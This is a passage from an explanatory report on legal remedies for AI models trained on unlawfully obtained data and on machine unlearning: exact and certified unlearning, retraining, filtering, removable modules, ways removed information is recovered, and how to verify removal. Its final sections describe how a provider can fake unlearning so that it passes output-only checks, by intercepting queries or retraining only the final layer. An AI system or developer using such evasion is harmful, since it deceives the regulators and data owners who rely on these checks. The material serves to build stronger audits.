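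ROSS's main defence was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh at least four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. ROSS won on the third factor because its answers contained none of the copied text, and the trial judge thought the amount that reached the public mattered more than the amount copied during training. ROSS still lost because its copying was commercial, was done to build a rival product, and could harm both the market for Westlaw and a potential market for AI training data.

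ROSS also argued that it had copied the headnotes only at an intermediate step, when it turned them into numerical data for training. Courts had accepted similar arguments from software developers who copied a rival's code to make their own programs compatible with it. The District of Delaware distinguished those cases because they concerned computer code. It also reasoned that the developers had needed to copy the code to reach ideas that copyright does not protect, whereas ROSS could have written its questions without the headnotes.

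On appeal, ROSS described its product as having "only non-infringing outputs", according to the questions listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled against ROSS in September 2026. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the intermediate training step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law.

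ROSS's clean answers helped it even less on appeal. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit decided the third fair use factor against ROSS because ROSS had taken more than it needed. ROSS already had about ten million court opinions and could have written its own questions from them, and the court remarked that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but that made no difference because each headnote is a complete work.

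In *ROSS*, the court looked at the purpose of the finished product to decide whether the copying for training had been lawful, whereas a European regulator applying the GDPR starts with unlawful training and asks whether it affects deployment. Copying the same headnotes might have been fair use in a research project that did not compete with Westlaw. A court may also view copying for research less favorably if the developer later turns the model into a commercial product.

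*ROSS* does not settle the law for most current AI models. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, which writes new text, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in pending cases. A developer whose model writes novels and computer code can argue that the model's purpose differs from that of any one book in its training set. That argument would be harder for the investment firm to make if it had trained its model on a rival's copyrighted share tips to sell tips of its own.

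### The settlement over pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that training language models on the authors' books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

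The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, but not to delete or retrain any model. The authors gave up claims over past conduct but kept their right to sue over the models' outputs.

That result fits the judge's reasoning. If obtaining and keeping the books was unlawful but training on them was lawful, the legal problem was limited to the files and did not extend to what a model had learned from them. But a settlement reflects what both parties can accept, so this one does not show that a court would have refused to order a model deleted. It also gives little help to someone whose complaint is about the training itself. If the investment firm deleted the stolen memo but kept the model, the bank that wrote the memo would be unlikely to feel that the firm had returned what it took.

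### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models along with the data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The main early orders covered the following:

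| Year | Company | Alleged wrong | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceived Facebook users to obtain their data | The data, and algorithms or equations that came from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo app | Used photos for face recognition without proper consent | Photos, face embeddings and models |
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and models built with them |
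| 2023 | Edmodo, an education platform | Collected children's data without valid consent | The data, and models built with them |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Let staff view private videos and used videos for training without consent | The videos it had wrongly reviewed, and models derived from them |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Used face recognition on shoppers unfairly | Images of shoppers, and models derived from them |

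The FTC's Everalbum order set the pattern for later ones. Mintz reports that the company had 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the users' data. This wording would have covered a model trained on a million photos even if only one belonged to a user who had not consented. The FTC would not have needed to show that the photo had changed the model's behaviour, only that the model had been trained on it.

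World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* gives the argument for such a strict rule, which is that a company that deletes the photos but keeps the model also keeps the gains from its wrongdoing. The argument is strong when most of a model's ability comes from the unlawful data, but weaker when the data made no measurable difference, because then the company gained little or nothing from them.

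In Rite Aid's case, by contrast, the FTC objected to how the company had used a face recognition system from a supplier, as the legal scholar Christina Lee explains in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025). The order covered models derived from data Rite Aid collected while using the system, so it may not have covered the supplier's model, which caused the harm. Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements with deletion terms after Cambridge Analytica, up to early 2025. Because companies agreed to these terms, judges have had few chances to rule on whether the remedy was proportionate.

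### The FTC in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since become more cautious about AI enforcement. It set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* links this change of approach to President Trump's plan to remove barriers to AI. In March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the actual problem.

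On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014, OkCupid had given users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, which trained face recognition models on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the transfer broke OkCupid's own privacy policy and that users did not know about it. The settlement imposed no financial penalty but permanently barred OkCupid and its parent company, Match, from misrepresenting how they collect and share data. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

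Clarifai nevertheless deleted three million photos and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told the office of Lori Trahan, a congresswoman, that it had deleted the models. The assurance about the models may be weaker, because a false certification to a regulator can have serious legal consequences.

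Companies were still deleting models in 2026, but in this case the pressure came at least partly from Congress and the press. The deletion also came twelve years after the transfer, and in that time a company could have used a model's outputs to train later models. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, a lawyer could argue either way about whether such a later model was developed "in part" with the original data.

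### Trade secrets and a causal threshold

Trade secret law treats unlawful acquisition and unlawful use as separate wrongs. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company that steals a rival's chemical recipes has misappropriated them even if it never trains a model on them. American courts also count relying on a secret to speed up research or development as use, which seems to cover training. It is less clear whether each later answer from the model is a further use of the recipes.

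That question matters most for a company that buys the model without knowing about the theft. The American statute covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. A letter from the rival about the theft could therefore make the buyer's continued use of the model unlawful, even though the model has not changed. Unlike the Everalbum order, this rule makes the lawfulness of using the model depend on what the user knows.

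The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 adds a causal test. It defines infringing goods as those whose design, functioning or production, among other things, "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully obtained secret. Courts can order a company to recall or destroy such goods, or remove the feature that makes them infringing. The directive does not mention trained models, and a court would first have to decide whether weights are goods. If they are, comparing the company's model with the twin would be natural evidence. Suppose the company's model finds a useful catalyst after 40 experiments. The recipes were of little benefit if the twin needs 45 experiments, but the benefit was plainly significant if it needs 4,000.

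Courts have little experience of applying these rules to models trained on stolen secrets. A claimant in the United States can ask for an injunction, compensation for its losses, the defendant's unjust gains, or in some cases a reasonable royalty. Judges sometimes limit an injunction to the time the defendant would have needed to develop the same knowledge lawfully. Such an order could bar a company from using its model for two years without requiring it to destroy the model. A time limit suits secrets that competitors could eventually work out themselves. It would also suit the merger memo, which loses most of its value when the companies announce the deal.

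### The fruit of the poisonous tree

Lee connects the deletion of models trained on unlawful data with a doctrine from American criminal procedure, the "fruit of the poisonous tree". Courts generally exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unconstitutional search, along with further evidence that the search led to. In *Silverthorne Lumber v. United States* (1920), officers unlawfully seized a company's papers and copied them. After a court made them return the originals, prosecutors used what they had learned to subpoena the same papers. The Supreme Court did not allow the subpoena. The investment firm would be in a similar position to the prosecutors if it returned the memo but kept the model.

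The doctrine has three main exceptions, and each suggests a different defence for the firm.

Under the independent source exception, prosecutors may use evidence that the police also obtained by separate, lawful means. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents unlawfully entered a warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They then obtained a search warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible if the warrant was independent of the unlawful entry, which it would not be if the entry had prompted the agents to ask for it.

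The firm's independent source would be the twin. If the twin recommends A from public news and the firm buys on that advice, the purchase does not depend on the memo. But the firm must have had an independent reason to consult the twin about A. If it asked only because the original model had recommended A, the memo prompted the question, much as the unlawful entry might have prompted the request for a warrant. The firm could avoid this problem by running the twin on every share it follows.

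The inevitable discovery rule lets courts admit evidence that the police obtained unlawfully but would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), police improperly obtained information from a suspect, who then led them to a murdered girl's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the searchers would have found the body in much the same condition. It required prosecutors to prove this on the balance of probabilities.

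The firm would need this defence if it had bought A on the original model's advice and only later showed that the twin would have given the same answer. The lawful route is then hypothetical, so the quality of the comparison matters more. In *Nix*, the search was already under way, and a firm that had trained its twin before the purchase would have similar evidence. A firm that built the twin after a complaint could choose the random seed or settings that gave the answer it wanted.

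Copyright law treats this argument differently. The Third Circuit rejected ROSS's defence partly because the company could have made a similar product lawfully by writing its questions from the free opinions. A criminal court applying *Nix* asks whether the police gained anything from their misconduct, whereas the court in *ROSS* asked whether the company had needed to copy, and the easy alternative showed that it had not. The same fact about the twin could therefore hurt a developer in a copyright case even if it would help in another kind of case.

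Attenuation applies when the link between the misconduct and the evidence has become too weak to justify excluding the evidence. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court said that evidence is not legally tainted merely because the police would not have found it without the misconduct. One defendant had returned voluntarily several days after an unlawful arrest and made a statement, which the Court allowed the prosecution to use. Judges now consider how much time has passed, whether anything intervened, and how flagrant the misconduct was.

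A large p(x) − q(x) would not decide the case under this test, because causation is necessary but not sufficient. The firm might argue that months of further training on public news had weakened the link. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that traces of the original training usually survive such training, so the firm would have to measure the remaining effect. It might also argue that the portfolio manager made her own decision to approve the purchase. That argument is poor if she simply followed the recommendation, and better if she researched A thoroughly herself, although the model may still have drawn her attention to A. The weights do not show how flagrant the misconduct was. Training on a stolen memo can change them in exactly the same way as training on a misfiled one, but a judge would have good reason to treat the two firms differently.

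### Where the analogy fails

The exclusionary rule exists mainly to deter police misconduct. It generally doesn't apply when a private person steals evidence and hands it to the government, so it doesn't directly govern a private firm's model. More importantly, a judge can exclude one exhibit and let the trial continue with the others. The memo has no separate place in the model's weights, so without some way to remove its effect, a court can only allow or forbid the whole model, even if the other 9,999 documents in the folder were lawful.

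In *Nix*, the Supreme Court said that exclusion should leave the police in the same position as if they had done nothing wrong, not a worse one. If the same principle applied here, the firm should end up with the twin. Deleting the whole model would also take away what the firm had lawfully learned from the other documents. Lee makes the related argument that having no model is not the only possible comparison.

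She also argues that deletion can have little effect on the wrongdoer but burden innocent companies, because many businesses may depend on one model. In the OkCupid case, for example, the site that had broken its own privacy policy paid no fine, while Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, gave up its models. If an AI supplier had trained a widely used model on the stolen memo, an order to delete the model would disrupt hospitals and schools that had no interest in company A.

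Replacing the model with its twin would spare those customers, but it may not deter the firm. If retraining takes a weekend, a firm could use forbidden data until somebody noticed and then pay only for the extra computing time. It would also keep any profits it had made on A's shares unless a court took them separately.

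## Removing information from a trained model

A court would not have to allow or forbid the whole model if the firm could remove the memo's effect and keep what the model learned from the other 9,999 documents. Computer scientists call this unlearning. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Some methods guarantee this result but take a lot of computing time. Others take little, but tests often find the supposedly removed information still in the weights.

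### Exact and approximate unlearning

The same training procedure and data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare the models a developer could get by training on all the data and then unlearning some of it with those it could get by never using that part. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. With D for the folder, m for the memo, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method:

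P(U(A(D), m) ∈ T) = P(A(D without m) ∈ T), for every set of models T

The twin is one of the models that training without the memo could produce. An unlearned model can have different weights from the twin and still meet this definition, because the definition applies to the procedure, not to a single result. For the same reason, an outsider with only the weights cannot tell whether the unlearning was exact.

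Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. Its formal version, certified unlearning, borrows from differential privacy, a method of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses two numbers, ε and δ, to set the permitted difference:

P(U(A(D), m) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without m) ∈ T) + δ

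The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. Let T be the set of models that would probably recommend company A today, and suppose that 1 per cent of models trained without the memo belong to T. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, at most about 1.1 per cent of unlearned models can belong to T. If ε is 3, the limit is about 20 per cent, which is too loose to be much use to the firm.

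A developer that trains with differential privacy from the start meets this standard without unlearning anything. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) explains that if nobody can tell whether the memo was in the training data, the developer doesn't need to remove it later. However, strong privacy guarantees can make the model less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the memo would still have some influence. Reducing that influence to zero would require ε = 0 for every document, and the model would then learn nothing from the folder.

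### Retraining all or part of the model

The simplest exact method is to delete the memo from the training data, go back to weights from before the model trained on it, and train again. This takes little work if the memo was used only in fine-tuning, but if it was in the pre-training data, each deletion request could mean months of work.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce this cost with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which the developer has to set up before anyone asks for a deletion. Suppose the firm divides its 10,000 documents into 20 shards of 500 and trains a separate copy of the base model on each, with no updates shared between copies. To get a recommendation, the firm runs all 20 copies and averages their probabilities or takes a vote. If the memo is in shard 7, the firm deletes it and retrains only that shard's copy on the other 499 documents.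 If training all the copies costs $100,000, retraining one costs about $5,000.

Slicing can reduce the cost further. The firm divides each shard into, say, ten slices and saves the weights before adding each one. At each step, the copy trains on all the slices added so far. If the memo was in the last slice, the firm repeats only the final step, which costs about $900. If it was in the first, the firm must repeat all ten steps. Slicing saves about 30 per cent on average across the ten positions.

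Sharding also weakens the memo's influence before anyone deletes it. If the memo raises one copy's probability of recommending A from 0.05 to 0.60, the average over 20 copies rises by less than 0.03. The firm should put the bankers' memo, the lawyer's copy and the analyst's email in the same shard. If they were in three different shards, three copies of the model would be trained on information about the merger, and all three would need retraining.

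The drawback is that each copy learns from only a small part of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. For eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. When they started from a model that had already learned from other images, accuracy on such complex tasks fell by only about 2 points.

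The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the overhead of sharding prohibitive for large language models. This is a strong objection to pre-training 20 such models, but it matters less for a firm that fine-tunes, because the firm could keep one base model and train a small add-on for each shard. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) list several such methods in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*.

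### Adjusting the finished weights

If the firm did not shard its data, it can try to correct the finished weights. One way is to take a Newton step, which is closely related to the influence function. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, removing the 30 should lower the mean from 10 to 5, but the influence estimate gave 6. A Newton step uses the slopes and curvatures of only the four remaining numbers. At 10, the slopes add up to 20 and the curvatures to 4, so the correction is −20/4 = −5, which gives the correct mean of 5.

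The Newton step is exact here because the loss is a parabola. In other models it leaves a small error, which developers hide by adding random noise to the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues accept that this works for simple models such as linear regression, but they do not accept that it extends to neural networks in general.

For large language models, developers mostly use cheaper methods that guarantee nothing. Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training rule:

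θ(new) = θ(old) + η · ∇L(memo)

One method trains the model in steps, each of which makes it less likely to produce the memo's text. Developers usually also train it on a sample of other documents so that it keeps its general abilities. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject. Both methods need far less computing time than repeating pre-training.

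Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The twin would give the merger price roughly the same low probability as any other plausible number, but gradient ascent can push the model's probability far below that.

Methods that use only the trained model and the data to be deleted also face a theoretical limit. For example, a model that stores only the highest number in its training data will be the same whether it was trained on 10 and 3 or on 10 and 7. If somebody deletes the 10, the model should store 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, but neither the model nor the deleted number shows which. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) concludes that such methods can succeed only if the model has stored enough information about its training data to distinguish these cases. The firm should therefore keep the lawful documents in its folder, in case it needs to retrain.

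### Whether the information is gone or only hidden

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) set a strict standard for removal. If the memo had given a different price, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. To approximate this, they applied unlearning methods to a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, then briefly retrained the model on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. The facts were unrelated to each other, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers.

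For facts from pre-training, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Unlearning had therefore left most of the information in the weights.

The results were better for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which is also how the memo entered the firm's model. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2 per cent accuracy after similar training, so there may have been little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset.

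Later work gives the firm less reason for optimism. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on the personal details of 400 invented people and then tried to remove some of them. After they applied a version of gradient ascent, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the correct letters and digits had unusually low probabilities, and the researchers used these to recover up to 97 per cent of the postcodes. They needed access to the model's probabilities, which the firm's engineers would have.

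The memo could leave the same kind of trace. If the unlearned model gives the true merger price a far lower probability than nearby prices, an engineer could infer the price from the gap. The model might also overcorrect and recommend A with probability 0.001 when the twin's probability is 0.05, so its advice would still be causally tainted.

Further training can restore information that a developer removed, even if the new training data is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored two unlearned models' performance by training them on unrelated data. The problem remained in May 2026, when *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) described its causes as poorly understood. A firm that regularly updates its trading model on public news could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning.

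*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method slowed the return of removed answers more than older methods did, even when the researchers retrained the model on the removed data itself. The method still did not match a model retrained without that data.

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by rounding its weights to fewer possible values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that this can bring back removed knowledge, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the changed weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as it would have been without unlearning.

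Larger changes survive rounding but can damage the model's other abilities. By 2026, compression restored removed information less consistently. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method whose effects mostly lasted after compression to 8 and 4 bits per weight, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Hu and colleagues also found that compression recovered little of their invented personal data, but they recovered nearly all the postcodes from the same kind of model by examining its probabilities. Passing a compression test is therefore weak evidence of removal.

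### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid these problems by removing prohibited data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. In one version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing time used for training.

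The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the forbidden biology when it appeared in the prompt. Likewise, the twin could act on the memo if a search tool retrieved it from the archive.

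A filter can also remove parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing time. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. If a long email mentions the merger once, the firm could similarly hide that sentence and keep the rest.

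Rathi and Radford also measured how much retraining it took to restore the missing ability. For the largest model, it took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends a good deal on how the developer filters.

These filters identify documents by subject, but whether a firm may use a document often depends on where it came from. The wording of a merger memo does not show whether the firm stole it, received it as a lender or found it in a public court file. The firm can better identify forbidden material by checking its records of sources and permissions and searching for emails and notes that repeat the secret information.

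### Confining data to removable parts of a model

Filtering requires developers to know before training what information they will later want to remove. Another approach is to train on the sensitive data but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the model that developers can switch off.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small set of weights for one subject. Text labelled as about that subject could change only the reserved weights. For text labelled as ordinary, they set the reserved weights to zero and trained the others, so the model learned to work without the reserved weights. Unlabelled text could change both sets of weights. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

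They applied this to biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Training took about 6 per cent more computing time to reach the same general performance. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model again:

| Method | Tokens of biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Reserved weights | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
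| Filtering out biology only | 85 million |
| RMU | 13 million |

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four sensitive subjects its own removable module. One training run produced five versions of a model, one with no modules and four with one module each, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. The results closely matched those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

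Removable modules worked better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. With modules, the model performed on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model would after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. This would help a firm that had labelled the memo but missed the analyst's email.

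Modules also suit data that a firm may use for only one purpose. The firm could train a module on its lending documents, switch it on for staff who price loans, and switch it off for traders. But this would not be exact unlearning. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with a model of 800 million weights, half of the training batches on sensitive subjects also changed the shared weights, so the lending documents could still affect the traders' version. The researchers also do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

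### When public news implies the merger

Suppose the firm deletes the memo and retrains the model, but the folder also holds a newspaper story reporting that the buyer's executives visited A's factories with their bankers and that A's chief executive had cancelled a long-planned expansion. The retrained model might work out from the story that a merger is likely.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that, when tested directly, seemed to have unlearned that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. But the model retained two other facts that together imply this one: Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties, and Brookfield Office Properties owns the complex.

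*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls for deep unlearning, which removes a fact and also prevents the model from deducing it from what it retains. In its tests on family relationships, removing one fact could require removing more than ten. None of the four methods tested on four models removed enough of the supporting facts while preserving enough of the others. In September 2026, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* was still addressing this problem, by tracing a fact back to those that support it and choosing which to remove.

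Deep unlearning would be the wrong remedy for the memo. Every investor can read the newspaper story, and the twin would also have trained on it. If the firm removed everything that pointed to a merger, it would also remove the story, which it had a right to use, and its model would have less information than its competitors' models. By contrast, a developer wants a model to be unable to work out how to make a dangerous virus from any source.

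A second company's model may also have learned a preference for A from the firm's market commentary, and retraining the firm's model would not remove it. To remove it, the second company would have to retrain its own model on commentary from the twin.

Training one model on another's outputs can also make unlearning harder to reverse. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained new models from random starting weights on the outputs of models that had undergone unlearning. The removed abilities were harder to restore in the new models than in the originals. But training the new models took as many steps as the original pre-training. The firm would need less computation to repeat its short fine-tuning run without the memo, and the resulting model would never have been trained on it.

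### Three different aims

People use "unlearning" to mean removing the data's influence, removing the knowledge, or suppressing the output, which the memo shows are separate aims.

If the firm wants to remove the memo's influence, its model should match one trained without it. This is called exact unlearning, and it is the most natural answer to a complaint that the firm had no right to train on the memo. The model might still recommend A based on the newspaper story alone.

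Removing knowledge of the merger means that the model can neither state it nor work it out. The memo can still influence the model afterward, for example by leaving it with a general preference for mid-sized chemical companies. An engineer who asked only about the merger would miss that preference.

Suppressing the output is much easier. The firm could put A on a restricted list and have its software discard every recommendation to buy its shares. This would prevent the purchase even if the whole memo were still in the weights. But it would also block a purchase that the twin would have recommended from public news alone, and it would not stop the memo from affecting advice about other companies.

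## Verifying that information has been removed

Suppose the investment firm used a bank's memo to train its trading model, and now tells the bank that the model no longer holds anything from the memo. The bank can't confirm this by asking the model about company A, because the firm's software may be discarding the answers. The firm also has reasons to pretend, since skipping the removal saves computing time and keeps the model more accurate, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*.

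The firm's own compliance department can usually assume that the engineers are honest, so it only needs to know whether their method worked. A regulator, the bank, or a company buying the model can't assume this and needs a check that would work even if the firm were cheating.

### What the verifier can see

A verifier with access only to a model's outputs can send prompts and read the answers. A verifier with the weights can also measure exact probabilities and examine the model's internal activity. A verifier with the training record (including the data, settings and intermediate weights) can repeat parts of the training and compare the results.

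Xue and colleagues divide existing checks into behavioural checks, which judge a model by its responses, and parametric checks, which examine its weights or numbers calculated from them. They warn that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a provider could publish only the favourable results. The bank should therefore choose its checks before the firm runs any.

### Membership inference with a group and with one record

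The most common behavioural check is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. A simple version measures whether the model predicts the record unusually well. The tester sets the threshold for "unusually well" using similar records that were never in the training data. If 1 per cent of those records pass it, the test's false alarm rate is 1 per cent.

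Suppose the firm says it has removed 1,000 client emails, and the test detects 5 per cent of records that are still in a model. If a fraction f of the emails remains, the expected number of flagged emails is:

1,000 × [0.05f + 0.01(1 − f)] = 10 + 40f

The test should flag about 10 emails if all of them are gone and about 50 if all of them remain. If the results for different emails are independent, these counts typically vary by chance by about 3 and 7 respectively, so the tester can easily tell the two cases apart. A count of 30 would suggest that about half the emails remain.

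The same test is nearly useless for a single memo. Suppose the bank thinks the memo is equally likely to be gone or to remain. If the test doesn't flag the memo, the probability that it remains falls only from 50 to 49 per cent, because the test misses 95 per cent of the records that are still there. A flag would raise the probability to 83 per cent, but the test would flag the memo only 5 per cent of the time even if the firm hadn't removed it.

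Tests for removal can be weak in practice. *UNO* (2025) reports a membership test on generative models after unlearning that detected 1 to 4 per cent of records at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even with the best threshold, it was right only 53 per cent of the time. A tester should therefore run the same test on the model from before unlearning. If the test detects almost nothing in that model either, detecting nothing after unlearning is not evidence that the information was removed.

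### Auditing the method with invented data

An auditor who controls the training data can run a much stronger test. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership inference to estimate ε, which limits how far unlearned models may differ from models never trained on the data.

To apply their design to the firm, an auditor could write two batches of invented merger memos and toss a coin to choose one. The firm would train on its folder plus the chosen batch, then unlearn that batch. The auditor would see only the resulting model and guess which batch had been in it. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the auditor could do no better than chance. For a method that meets the guarantee with δ = 0, the probability of a correct guess is at most:

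e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

The exponent is 2ε because each of the two possible models may differ from a clean model by up to ε, in opposite directions. If the auditor is right 90 per cent of the time, e^(2ε) must be at least 9, so ε must be at least 1.1. In practice, the auditor reports a somewhat lower figure to allow for lucky guesses. With more batches, the auditor can detect larger values of ε.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled photographs, and a small text model on Shakespeare's plays. These are the lower bounds on ε that they found, using photographs that they had chosen for removal at random:

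| Unlearning method | Photographs | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Correction using the Hessian | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping, which has a formal guarantee | about 0 | not tested |

An ε of 3 was too loose to be much use to the firm, and an ε of 142.5 gives no meaningful guarantee. The proof that the Hessian method works applies only to losses with a simple bowl shape, which neural networks do not have. An auditor who read the proof without checking that assumption would have approved the method.

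A low result is harder to interpret, because the audit gives only a lower bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues got a bound near zero for model clipping even when they set its guaranteed ε as high as 100,000. The method may remove far more information than it guarantees, or the audit may miss what remains. Gradient ascent did well on Shakespeare and badly on photographs, so a good result on one task is also weak evidence about another.

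For each method without a guarantee, the auditors trained and unlearned 50 times to calibrate their guesses and 10 more times to score them. They also knew the starting weights and the order of the data. The investment firm could repeat a short fine-tuning run 60 times, but a developer could not do the same with months of pre-training. The audit also tests the method rather than any particular model, so a dishonest firm could pass it and then never apply the method to the model it uses for trading.

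### Changing the answers and leaving the model alone

A firm can also fake the results of tests on the model itself. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, did this with image classifiers in two ways. To fake the removal of a whole category, such as all pictures of one person, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into an answer. To fake the removal of individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added software that recognised those exact pictures and returned the model's answer to a similar picture outside its training data.

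Three checks that use only outputs, one of them a leading membership inference test, accepted on average 97.0 per cent of the fakes for whole categories and 97.7 per cent of those for individual pictures. The firm could similarly intercept every question about company A and return the twin's answer. A verifier might rephrase the questions to catch a filter that looks for exact wording, but the firm could use a broader one.

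Zhou and colleagues therefore propose to compare the internal activity of the original model with that of the supposedly unlearned one. For each deleted picture, their check measures four changes:

- which internal units respond most strongly
- the direction of the whole pattern of activity
- which other pictures produce the most similar patterns
- how well the picture still fits with others of its category

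It makes the same measurements on similar pictures that the provider was allowed to keep. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the four changes are larger for the deleted pictures than chance would explain.

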